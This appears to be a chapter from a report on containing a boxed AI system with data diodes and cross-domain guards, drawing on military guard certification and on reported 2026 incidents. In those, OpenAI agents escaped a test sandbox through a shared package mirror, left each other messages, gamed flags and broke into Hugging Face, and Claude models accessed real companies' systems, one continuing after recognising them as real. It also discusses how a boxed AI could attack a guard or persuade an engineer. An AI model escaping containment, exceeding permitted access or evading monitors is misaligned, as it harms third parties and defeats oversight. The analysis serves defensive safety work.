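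### From retyping to automatic release

People did this work before machines did. Loughry compares guards to wartime censors, who cut the names of towns out of soldiers' letters. Later, an operator with a switch sat between two teletypewriters, read each message from one network and retyped it into the other, sometimes with changes. This was slow, but only characters the operator chose to type could cross, so nothing hidden in the original file went with them.

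The method lasted until the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States had to share data quickly with a large coalition. Some commanders bypassed the rules that limited connections between their networks, and secrets leaked. That experience led to Radiant Mercury, which Loughry identifies as the first automated cross-domain device. Officials tested it with extraordinary care because nobody had previously trusted a machine to decide whether to release secrets.

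Judging by the commanders' behaviour, people may find another way to move data if a guard on an AI system delays work they urgently need.

### One message through a guard

Suppose a secret naval network holds a report on a ship, and an ally needs it. The report has four fields: the time, the position, the type of ship and the name of the sensor that detected it. A guard might handle it as follows:

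1. The guard ends the sender's connection instead of passing it on. It keeps the message and discards the network addresses and headers around it.
2. It checks that the message has exactly four fields, each with permitted characters and a permitted length, and rejects anything else.
3. It deletes the sensor's name, rounds the position and checks that the ally may know about this type of ship. It then writes a new message from the approved values.
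4. A separate program checks the new message against its own, shorter list of rules.
5. If the rules cannot settle the matter, perhaps because the format allows a written remark, the guard holds the message for a human reviewer.
6. The approved message crosses a one-way link, and software on the far side puts it into the protocol that the ally's network uses.
7. The guard logs what arrived, what left and which rules it applied.

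Real products use many of these steps. The diode that Fernández Otero describes strips out routing information before the data crosses, and its receiving half builds new headers. Engineers call the changes in the third step sanitisation, which Loughry defines to include removing information, making it less precise and disguising its source. The fourth step follows a guard that Loughry studied, whose designers added an independent "output guard" as a backup, modelled on the rule that two people must be present to open a bank vault.

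Logging can conflict with keeping the channel open. According to Loughry, buyers commonly require a guard to shut down when its log is full. The shutdown prevents data from leaving unrecorded, but it also cuts off a ship that depends on reports sent through the guard.

Ordinary documents are harder to handle than four-field messages. In Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity*, John Meyer, a vice president at the contractor Arcfield, describes guards that clean an infected document and send it on instead of leaving it in quarantine. He gives no figures for how well this works. Cleaning removes only malicious code, so a report that recommends a fatal dose in plain words would pass through with the dose unchanged.

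### The American approval process

A single office at the National Security Agency (NSA) oversees guards across the US government. NSA's web page *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* states that the office writes the security requirements, oversees the testing programme and researches threats to guards. The requirements belong to a strategy called Raise the Bar, which covers every guard that protects US classified information or is sold for export.

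The office updates the requirements every year to address new threats and newly found weaknesses, according to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a set of Defense Department slides (Adam, 2024). The office keeps the full text on a government site that requires an official access card, so outsiders can follow the steps of the process but cannot judge how demanding the requirements are.

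A department that thinks it needs a guard should first consider changing its own system so that it does not. If it still needs one, Adam recommends buying an existing product, or paying to modify one, before building anything new. The guard must appear on the NSA office's approved list before the department can deploy it. Testing takes several forms:

| Assessment | Occasion | What the testers examine |
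|---|---|---|
| Full laboratory assessment | A new product | Every feature, including those the customer does not plan to use |
| Delta laboratory assessment | A changed product | Every change since the last test |
| Regression assessment | After repairs | The changes that fix earlier problems |
| Site assessment | A particular installation | The guard where it will operate, or where staff configure it before delivery |

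Officials estimate the risk before the site assessment and again afterwards, once they can see the guard as installed. Inspectors then visit to check compliance, and the site must renew its accreditation every year. Loughry described approvals that could last up to three years.

For the guards Loughry studied, the laboratory tested the program with a sample set of rules, and the site tested the rules that would decide which data left. A flexible guard could therefore pass in the laboratory and still release the wrong data at a site with badly written rules. In one dispute, a certifier wanted to remove an adaptable feature for this reason, and the developer replied that no accreditor would approve a foolish configuration.

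Other countries divided the work differently when Loughry wrote in 2014. Britain ran a scheme for certifying security products under the Common Criteria, an international standard, and Australia and New Zealand shared another. Members of the Common Criteria agreement accepted one another's certificates up to level 4 of 7. Above that level, the NSA barred products that had not been evaluated in the United States. New Zealand publishes its government's rules on diodes in a public security manual, whereas the text of Raise the Bar is restricted.

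### An evaluation that never finished

Loughry worked as a programmer for a company that made guards and took part in much of what the thesis describes. The account is therefore unusually detailed, but Loughry had a stake in the events. The thesis follows two attempts to get versions of one product approved, which Loughry calls R and describes as a descendant of Radiant Mercury.

The first attempt began in 2004. The company wanted to sell a limited version of R to a foreign customer, who required a Common Criteria certificate at level 4. R already ran at hundreds of sites, so the company expected to hand over existing documents and finish in about a year. The evaluation took nearly eighteen months, cost more than a million dollars and produced no certificate.

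The design documents caused much of the trouble. The evaluators wanted documents that described the program's internal workings at two levels of detail. The originals dated from the early 1990s, when R communicated only over serial cables. Some had disappeared, and the rest described versions long out of use. Loughry tried to generate replacements automatically from the program's source code. The testing laboratory preferred diagrams of how data moved, but only two engineers knew much of what was needed to draw them.

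The company also had to choose how much of the product to submit for evaluation. Submitting less makes an evaluation quicker and cheaper but leaves more functions unexamined. No standard list of requirements for guards existed at the time. Loughry, who wrote the document that defined what would be evaluated, thought it would be dishonest to include only the functions this customer would use, so the evaluation covered all of this version's functions.

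Less than a week before the last documents were due, the customer's security adviser examined the whole system that the guard would join and declared it unfit for purpose. The adviser had some criticisms of R but objected mainly to another part of the system. One complaint was that servers were running an unpatched version of Windows. The customer cancelled the project at once.

Loughry believes that R would otherwise have passed. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether the guard was secure. It shows why a customer needs to examine the machines on both sides of a guard, because a certificate for the guard does not cover them.

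### The boundary of a certificate

A more recent product illustrates the narrow approach. Fernández Otero's document for the OPSWAT diode claims level 4 of the Common Criteria, with the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis. The evaluated boundary contains the program that sends data, the program that receives it and the altered optical modules that make the link one-way. These parts lie outside it:

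- the programs that translate between the link and ordinary protocols, such as those for email and industrial equipment
- the web page and command line where administrators change the settings
- the database that stores those settings
- the network cards and the fibre-optic cable
- the system log

The optical modules enforce the link's direction, so a fault in the web settings page or the database should not make it two-way. The modules do not protect the choice of what data crosses. Administrators select the data on the settings page, the database stores their choice, and the evaluated programs act on it. If someone alters the database, those programs may send the wrong data, though still in only one direction. An investigator would then turn to the log, which was also outside the evaluation.

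The document also assumes that nobody with authorised physical access will act maliciously. The certificate therefore gives no assurance against an engineer whom a boxed AI system has persuaded to help it.

### A certification that succeeded

The company tried again with R in November 2009, this time with a version for American military and intelligence users. The supplier of its computers was phasing out the old models, so R had to move to a new version of its operating system and a different type of processor. R was also the first guard to go through a new approval process, which was equally unfamiliar to the certifiers and the company. The list of requirements had 653 lines, compared with about 40 under the old rules.

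After the company tested the guard, independent contractors repeated its tests. Government specialists then tried to break in, while another team of contractors ran the company's tests again. The last stage took place at US Strategic Command, the first site that would use the new version.

The main round of government testing produced 101 findings. The company addressed 25 of them by changing the software, about 20 by changing the configuration and another 20 by changing the documentation. Some of the rest were invalid, and a few remained. Certain old weaknesses came up in every certification of R and stayed in the product because nobody would pay to fix them. Strategic Command approved the guard for operation in the third week of August 2010, while the specialists were still trying to break in.

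Approval therefore meant that an official had accepted a known list of faults and whatever the testers had yet to discover. Loughry points out that testers stop trying to break into a product only when time or money runs out. Loughry also reports that the testers came back with more findings when the company disputed the first ones, but sent no further reports when it agreed. If this pattern is general, the number of faults in a test report depends partly on how the developer responded to earlier findings, so a short list is weaker evidence of security than it seems.

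Government testers kept reporting a theoretical weakness in R, and the company kept dismissing it because its engineers could not see how an attacker would use it. The testers did not explain the attack they had in mind, and the company did not ask about it. Loughry later realised that the finding made sense only as a covert channel. Nobody had searched R for covert channels, because the level at which the government first approved it did not require a search.

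The testers said little about what they found because each finding reveals something about their methods, and they did not want companies to design products around their tests. A boxed AI system could learn from the same kind of information, so operators should keep reports on the guard's weaknesses out of the material they give the system.

### Repeated tests and independent tests

Several agencies may have to approve the same guard, and each may demand its own tests. Loughry (2010), in *Unsteady Ground*, argues that officials confuse this repetition with defence in depth, which means using several different safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. The same contractors often repeat the same procedures, most of which the developer wrote, so later tests will usually miss any fault that the first ones missed.

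A new group with its own methods can add much more than repeating the same tests. After one agency had evaluated R many times, a different agency found a weakness that everyone had missed for years. The company with the boxed system would therefore do better to pay for one test designed and run by outsiders than for three more runs of its existing tests.

### What each accreditor knows

A guard connects at least two networks, each with an owner who has secrets to protect. A separate accreditor represents each owner and must formally accept the residual risk. Loughry (2012), in *Information Asymmetry in Classified Cross Domain System Security Accreditation*, points out that these accreditors see different risks in the same installation.

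The thesis turns this into a model. For accreditor i, let Aᵢ be the set of risks worth reducing and Bᵢ the set of risks that it is possible to reduce. The residual risk that this accreditor sees is Aᵢ − Bᵢ, meaning every risk in the first set that is not in the second. The residual risk of the whole installation combines the lists of all n accreditors:

R = (A₁ − B₁) ∪ (A₂ − B₂) ∪ … ∪ (Aₙ − Bₙ).

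Suppose the accreditor for an ordinary military network worries about forged messages and floods of traffic, and the guard can stop only the floods. The accreditor for a secret network knows of a classified attack against which there is no defence. The combined list of threats that remain contains forged messages and the classified attack, but the first accreditor is not cleared to know that the attack exists.

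The second accreditor has no good option. Calling the risk too high reveals that a secret threat exists and that nobody can stop it. Saying nothing means taking personal responsibility for a risk the accreditor considers intolerable. If a secret defence did exist, calling the risk acceptable could reveal the defence.

Loughry's remedy is to clear every accreditor to the highest level, even though security rules normally give people as little access as possible. This does not help when the networks belong to different countries. *Should the U.S. Navy Adopt a True Multi-Level Security Environment?* (Mannix, 2020) makes a related proposal, recommending investigating whether a single official could approve programmes that now need approval from several.

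The model explains why officials may fail to agree, but does not measure how safe a guard is. Combining the lists does not show which risks matter most, and it leaves out any risk that nobody has thought of. Loughry admits that validation is "almost completely lacking", though one experienced accreditor confirmed that the model matched real approvals. The thesis is based on two main cases, four interviews, and notes that Loughry had to retype outside the secure rooms where meetings took place.

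### Time and cost

The aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* entered a Virginia shipyard in 2007 for nine months of work. The plan included a new guard for the system that shows commanders the positions of forces around the ship. The guard needed a certified operating system that ran only on older machines, which the manufacturer no longer sold. Officials decided against buying second-hand machines because nobody could establish where they had been.

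The guard therefore needed a new version of its software, which had to be certified. The ship sailed before the software was ready, and specialists later flew out to install it at sea. The *Roosevelt* waited almost seventeen months, mostly for certification testing. Loughry describes such delays as routine. Between 1998 and 2006, R's developer ran out of approved computers three times and had to recover machines already in use on Navy ships.

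Strict certification can also weaken security, because installing a security patch changes the certified release and may invalidate its certificate. Loughry reports that some sites kept running old, unpatched systems and compensated with locked rooms and closer monitoring. The Defense Department now expects regular patching throughout a guard's life, according to Adam.

| Work | Time | Cost or effort |
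|---|---|---|
| R's unfinished evaluation, 2004–06 | Nearly 18 months | More than $1 million |
| R's successful certification, including later patches | 14 months | More than 11 person-years |
| A completely new guard, as estimated in 2024 | At least 2 to 5 years | Millions of dollars |

Each installation adds to these costs. Loughry estimated that accrediting one site cost nearly as much as the guard's hardware and software combined. According to Adam, officials are pressing departments to replace local guards with shared services, partly to save money. A fault in a shared service could affect more users than a fault in a local guard.

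### What carries over to a boxed AI system

Several parts of this process would help the company with the boxed AI system, especially the fixed format. A guard can check a ship's position thoroughly because its designers know what every field means and which values it may contain. A guard could check a form limited to a compound's structure and dose just as thoroughly, but it could not check whether the compound is safe.

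Independent layers, such as the separate rewriter and checker described earlier, would also help, especially if different teams wrote them, though both teams may still know little about a new compound.

The company should also test each installation separately, because a limit of five millilitres an hour might suit the pumps in one hospital ward and be dangerous in another. Even if a laboratory has shown that the guard enforces the limit, someone who knows the ward still has to confirm that the limit is right.

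Naming a person who must accept the residual risk may be the easiest practice to copy, but the choice of person matters. An accreditor of classified networks represents an owner who would suffer if the guard failed. In the example, by contrast, the company profits from a new drug while patients bear the risk of a delayed toxic effect. A company manager should not accept that risk alone. The hospital, or a regulator acting for patients, should also have to approve the installation.

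### What does not carry over

The most obvious difficulty is filtering free text. Secret documents often carry markings that show who may read them, and a filter can look for these or for known code words, but nobody marks a dangerous recommendation in a report written by an AI system. Government guards can hold unclear messages for a human reviewer, who is usually looking for secrets the government has already identified. A chemist reviewing a new proposal from an AI system may have no list to check it against.

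Certification also depends on the skill of the testers. In Loughry's cases, the government's specialists knew more about attacks than the company that built the guard, so their failure to break in was useful evidence that the guard was secure. It would be much weaker evidence that the guard could stop an AI system able to find attacks the specialists had never imagined. The company could use another AI system as a tester, but it would need grounds to trust that system's reports.

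Another problem is that a new guard takes years to develop, while AI developers may release several models in one year. A guard with fixed rules can stay in place when the model behind it changes, but the accreditor has to decide again, because the earlier decision depended on a judgement about what the old model could do. Loughry notes that approval to operate lapses if anyone makes a security-relevant change without permission, and a more capable sender is surely such a change.

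The problem is worse if the guard relies on an AI classifier. Anthropic published one design for its classifiers in 2025 and a substantially different one in 2026. Under the American process, testers would have to assess each new version. For ordinary software, they could save time by testing only what had changed, but retraining a classifier can alter its decisions on any input.

### The missing failure record

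The service record of guards is weak evidence that they are reliable, because governments classify test reports, unfixed faults and often the guards' locations. Supporters can point out that R alone ran at hundreds of sites and that the public has heard of few failures in such products. But if each failure had a 2 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be a 55 per cent chance that the public had heard of none after 30 failures.

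Owners may not notice every failure, since a leak can copy a secret and leave the original in place. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many guards are in use. A White House memorandum of January 2022 ordered defence and intelligence agencies to inventory their guards, which suggests that even the government may not have had a complete list.

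## How guards and isolated test environments have failed

Governments rarely publish failures of their own guards, but companies have disclosed failures in commercial products that do similar work. These cases test the fourth premise, that a guard must process hostile data and so gives an adversary something to attack. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had reached the internet from test environments supposed to be cut off from it. Some of these failures began with a flaw in a guard. In others, a barrier people relied on was missing, or staff saw a warning and let the work continue.

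### Inspection devices that hostile files took over

The security company FireEye sold devices that monitored the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Each device received a copy of the traffic, extracted any files, scanned them for malicious software and alerted an administrator if it found some. Ormandy (2015), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, reported that a malicious file could take control of the device scanning it. An attacker only had to email the file to someone in the organisation, and the recipient did not need to open the message.

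FireEye's design depended on the device being able to safely open any file it needed to inspect. To handle many file formats, the device used a collection of helper programs, including open-source tools, and at least one was unsafe to use on hostile files. A device in this position can read an organisation's email, passwords and downloads, and some customers also configured theirs to alter traffic. CERT-EU's *Remote code execution vulnerability in jar analysis* (2015) warned that an attacker could use the flaw to steal confidential data, move around the network and spread a self-copying program across the internet.

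Ormandy and a colleague, Natalie Silvanovich, demonstrated the flaw in a laboratory, and Ormandy mentions no real attack. FireEye sent customers temporary protections within hours of the researchers' report and fixed the flaw within two days. Project Zero had already published research on attacks against security products from ESET, Kaspersky, Sophos and Avast, so FireEye was not the only vendor with this problem.

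A one-way link into the device would not have protected it, because the hostile file arrived in the permitted direction. A one-way link out would have been more useful. FireEye devices typically had a second connection to the internet for updates and management, which an intruder could use to send out stolen data. If the device's only outbound connection had been a diode carrying alerts to an isolated console, and staff had installed updates by hand, an intruder would have had much more trouble getting anything out.

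Attackers did exploit a similar flaw in Barracuda's Email Security Gateway, which screens messages before they reach an organisation's mail server. The flaw was in the module that first screens the attachments of incoming emails, so attackers could break into a gateway by sending it an attachment to screen. Barracuda (2023) identified the flaw on 19 May 2023, patched every gateway worldwide the next day and issued a second patch the day after. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Barracuda Urges Swift Replacement of Vulnerable ESG Appliances*, attackers had been using the flaw since at least October 2022, about seven months before Barracuda identified it.

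The patches closed the flaw but did not make the affected machines trustworthy again. In June, Barracuda urged customers to replace their gateways regardless of which patches they had installed. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, repeated the advice for affected machines in *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) and told customers to look for other signs of intrusion. It singled out customers who had managed the gateway with privileged passwords from elsewhere in their organisation, which an intruder might have obtained. Barracuda had investigated only its own product, so each customer had to find out whether the intruders had reached its other systems.

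A diode would have been difficult to fit here because mail servers reply to one another as they exchange messages. With a proxy on each side, a diode could have carried email inwards, including the malicious attachments. Intruders could then have taken over the gateway, but they could not have used the same link to take data out or to send the gateway further instructions based on what they found.

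If a file from the boxed AI system took over its guard in this way, the guard might let everything through without recording it. The company could limit the damage by putting a second, simpler check on a separate machine, keeping other systems' passwords off the guard, and having a spare ready to replace it. The boxed system would also face a harder task than Project Zero, which had test equipment from FireEye. A system behind a diode would have to attack a guard it could not examine, without seeing the result. The attack would be easier if the guard used common open-source tools, because the system may have learned their code during training.

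### Faulty software around a data diode

Products sold as data diodes contain software too. In September 2024, Turkey's national computer emergency team announced a path traversal flaw in DataDiodeX, made by DataFlowX Technology. This common type of flaw lets someone reach files outside the folder they are supposed to be confined to. NVD's *CVE-2024-6445 Detail* (2024), the US government's entry for the flaw, lists the affected versions as 3.0.0 and later, before the fix in 3.1.7.

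The Turkish team, TR-CERT, rated the flaw in DataDiodeX 10 out of 10 for severity, but this may overstate the danger. The score is for an attack that requires no account on the product, yet the team's title for the flaw, *Authenticated Local File Inclusion (LFI) in DataFlowX's DataDiodeX* (2024), suggests that the attacker must log in first. CISA's assessment in the same record lists no known exploitation, though it rates the possible technical impact as total.

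Neither entry suggests that data could travel backwards across the link, but the guarantee for the link does not cover the programs around it. Even if the link worked perfectly, an intruder might read data waiting to cross or find passwords for other machines, depending on which files they could reach. Fernández Otero's certification document for a different diode makes the same distinction, excluding the settings page and database from the evaluation.

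When a diode is used to box an AI system, a flaw on the receiving side matters much more than one on the sending side. If the system took over the sending software, it could ignore any size or format limits enforced there, but it still could not receive a reply. If it used its output to take over the receiving software, it would control a machine outside the box. The company should therefore enforce its limits on the receiving side or in hardware, and keep the first receiving machine as simple as possible.

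### Private data in an ordinary request

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In 2025, the firm Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider give Copilot instructions by emailing an employee. If Copilot retrieved the email while working, it could follow the instructions and put private data into a request to an outside server. The attack required no action from the employee (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). The flaw's public record in the GCVE database (2025) dates from 11 June. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known attacks on customers.

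In EchoLeak, the software that checked Copilot's output let out a request that looked ordinary but contained private data. Nobody had to take over that software, so EchoLeak supports the third premise more than the fourth. Copilot's designers had also given one system access to private documents, untrusted email and an outbound channel, and relied on it not to follow instructions from a stranger.

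An outbound diode like the one on the boxed system would still have let the private data out. An inbound diode, like those that bring public news into secret networks, would have blocked the leak, but it would also have stopped Copilot from requesting anything from outside.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who connected it to Gmail. The private data left from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer or company network could miss it, and even a perfect guard on that network would not have been in the data's path. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

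### The permitted route in OpenAI's tests

The most serious public case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Observers called it the first real-world loss of control over an AI system (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well models can attack software. In each task, a model has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden value called a flag. The models ran as agents, able to issue commands and work for long periods. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

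The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of packages from public collections. The mirror ran JFrog's Artifactory. It had its own internet access so that it could download packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI therefore had a policy like the intransitive ones described earlier. Agents could influence the mirror, and the mirror could contact the internet, but agents could not contact the internet directly. This worked only as long as the mirror did nothing except fetch packages. Models trained to find flaws in software found several in the mirror and used it to send other requests.

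The mirror also let the agents communicate. OpenAI meant to keep them separate, but they all used the same server and began leaving messages for each other on it. Lampson would have called this a storage channel. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory is not designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent stuck on one task could use discoveries made by hundreds of other agents.

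When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it described the environment as "highly isolated". Horatau (2026), a security engineer, disagrees in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, arguing that giving every agent access to one networked component was a familiar design mistake. The models needed considerable skill to find unknown flaws in that component, a commercial product. But Horatau is right that the design relied heavily on it, even though OpenAI had installed it to supply software, not to contain an attacker.

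### The warnings before the attack

The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that staff had several chances to stop the activity.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the mirror during training | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the mirror | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
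| 5 July | Another alert followed after heavy agent activity made the mirror fail | Staff found signs of a serious break-in and shut the mirror down |
| 5–6 July | Staff rebuilt the mirror | They removed a shared password, blocked the known weaknesses and told JFrog |
| 7 July | The repaired mirror was in service | Security testing resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route | No response until 19 July |
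| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | No response until 19 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alarm worked on 27 June, and the people who responded knew that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. But the leaders who handled the July shutdown did not know about the message board or why it mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", an admission that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted.

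The repairs blocked the known weaknesses, but every agent could still use a mirror with internet access. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed. Agents succeeded just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the mirror came back online.

Rebuilding the mirror also deleted the agents' messages, but it could not undo what the main model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet through the mirror. In training, the model sometimes earned rewards for using parts of its environment in ways OpenAI had not intended, and this behaviour became more common.

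### The attack and the agents' reasons

The agents found passwords and access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on 41 of its production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

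Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, told the police and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. After its own alert on 19 July, OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and realised that its models were responsible. By then, 12 days had passed since its agents regained internet access, and they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

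Nobody had told the models to leave the sandbox. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. The agents soon found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks, but then worried that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

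As noted in the first section, a system able to choose harmful output would not necessarily do so. In this incident, a narrow goal, a task that may have been impossible and a willingness to keep trying were enough to produce harmful output. Some agents also began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. This somewhat supports the thesis that many different goals lead a system to seek resources, but the evidence comes from one incident and mainly from one model.

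### Safeguards that OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, to measure the models' full abilities. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviews of actions that it uses in its products. The sandbox and its network controls were therefore the main barriers, so the incident is not evidence about how well the product safeguards would have worked.

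OpenAI has since tested some of these safeguards. In one experiment, using the software and instructions from its products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own safeguards after it knew what had gone wrong.

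Leaving the cybersecurity classifiers on would not have been a simple solution, because they would also have flagged the attacks on software that ExploitGym requires. A useful guard for such a test has to allow attacks on the assigned target and block all others, so a rule based on the target's address may work better than one based on the content of the commands.

Monitoring can work without blocking the test. OpenAI has expanded a system that reads its models' written reasoning, and estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. Those models often described their plans openly, and OpenAI had improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic for models that reveal less or for a new kind of attack.

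### What outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

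Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards had worked or how staff had responded, so the available information about the 27 June decision and the July repairs comes from OpenAI. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticises the agreement's limits as well as the missed warnings.

Because there was so much data, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although that model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. An organisation that relies on AI systems to inspect a boxed system's output would face the same problem.

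The two reports also differ on whether the agents managed to tamper with records. OpenAI saw no successful manipulation of the logs its monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records in which agents had deliberately made a command appear to return a false result, although every case looked like a small, obvious test. These findings may be compatible, since a log can accurately record a false result. This is a reason to record what crosses a boxed system's link on equipment outside the box, rather than rely on the system's own account of its actions.

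### A one-way link in OpenAI's case

The incident involved a guarded two-way service, not a diode. Agents sent requests to the mirror, received answers, and could try again after a failure, so they had the return path that a diode is meant to remove.

OpenAI could have used a diode to send a chosen set of packages into the test environment, with no network route out, so a compromised mirror could not have contacted the internet. This would have hindered tasks that needed packages nobody had anticipated. If researchers wanted results during a test, a separate outbound diode could have carried the flags and activity logs. Harmful output could still have left through that diode, but the agents could not have used it to explore another company's network and adjust their methods as they went.

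A hardware boundary would also have helped because the agents gained extensive control over software. After taking over the research cluster, they created new public entry points that might have exposed some internal systems to the internet. An intruder with administrator access can often change a boundary that exists only as a network setting, but cannot change the direction of an optical diode.

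A diode would not have stopped the agents from communicating through a shared mirror inside the environment. To prevent that, each sandbox would need its own copy of the mirror, or the shared mirror would have to be read-only for agents. After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research sandbox service and at first blocked all outbound network access for the service's workloads.

### A connection that nobody knew was open

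After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched for similar behaviour in 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems in six runs. Four of these runs affected the same organisation and the other two each affected a different one, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

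The environments belonged to Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for Anthropic. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the machines had a working internet connection that the models could use without defeating a guard.

The models had to find a flag on another machine, and at first they assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, the name of a fictional company in the test matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords from the real company and access to several hundred rows of its data. It continued after recognising that the company was real.

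Anthropic's other two models behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, and published a malicious software package. The other, a newer research model, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better. The evidence for this is weak, because each model faced a different situation and even the newest one stopped only after breaking in.

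Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate does not measure how often barriers fail, because the models in those six runs had no barrier to get past. It is also not a reliable guide to how often models with an open connection would attack real systems, because the total included runs without the same fault.

The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until July. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic acknowledges that it or Irregular could have tested every internet route before starting, watched the logs during the runs, or reviewed them more thoroughly afterwards. Site accreditation for government guards includes checking the actual installation, partly to catch such differences between the plan and what was built.

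A one-way link could have prevented these incidents if it had been the only connection. The models might still have sent data out through an outbound diode, but they could not have explored outside systems or received passwords from them. Disconnecting the machines completely would have worked even better. A diode beside the forgotten connection would not have helped, so someone would still have had to check for other routes.

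### Broken guards, missing walls and ignored alarms

These failures call for different remedies, and a single incident can involve more than one of them.

| Case | Broken guard | Missing wall | Missed or ignored alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireEye | A hostile file could take over the scanner | The scanner had its own internet connection | None known |
| Barracuda | Attackers took over the screening gateway | None known | About seven months passed before the company found the flaw |
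| DataDiodeX | Software around the link had a flaw | None known | None known |
| EchoLeak | Checks let private data out | Private data and untrusted email met in one assistant | None known |
| OpenAI | Agents took over the package mirror | Agents shared a server with internet access | Staff let testing continue after warnings |
| Anthropic | None | The internet connection was open | Nobody reviewed the logs closely enough in time |

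The FireEye and Barracuda cases support the fourth premise most directly, because attackers could take over the devices by sending them data they had to inspect. OpenAI's case shows that AI models can find and use such flaws in a commercial product without human direction. The premise is about exposure, though, which varies between guards. FireEye's scanner and Barracuda's gateway had to open files in many formats, while a guard that accepts only a few short fields, like the one for ship reports, needs far less software.

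None of these cases involves a strict fixed-format guard or an optical diode that carried data backwards. That is encouraging, but the public record is too incomplete to give a failure rate for either, as it is for government guards.

Anthropic's problem was an open connection, which better guards would not have fixed. The easiest precaution against this is to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before every test. The company with the boxed system should also repeat this check after any change to its equipment, since a technician can add a management port or a cable that had been left out in minutes.

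Preventing missed alarms requires changing how people decide whether to stop a test. In June, OpenAI's staff needed a reason to stop the test and decided they did not have one. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

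This rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, because most alarms are likely to be false when real attacks are rare. The company with the boxed system can accept more interruptions than many others could, since its staff can disconnect the receiving end of the link and keep the waiting designs for later inspection. Deciding when to reconnect it is harder. OpenAI found this when it restarted its tests two days after discovering a serious break-in. Whoever decides should see every earlier warning and know whether the repairs removed the route or only blocked the most recent way of using it.

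## What people and machines do with the output

A design that passes the guard does no harm until a person or machine builds it, runs it or acts on it. The fifth premise is that the receivers will do so. For people, this depends on how easily text can persuade them and how carefully they check what they approve. Many computers automatically open or run whatever reaches them in the right format.

### The AI-box games

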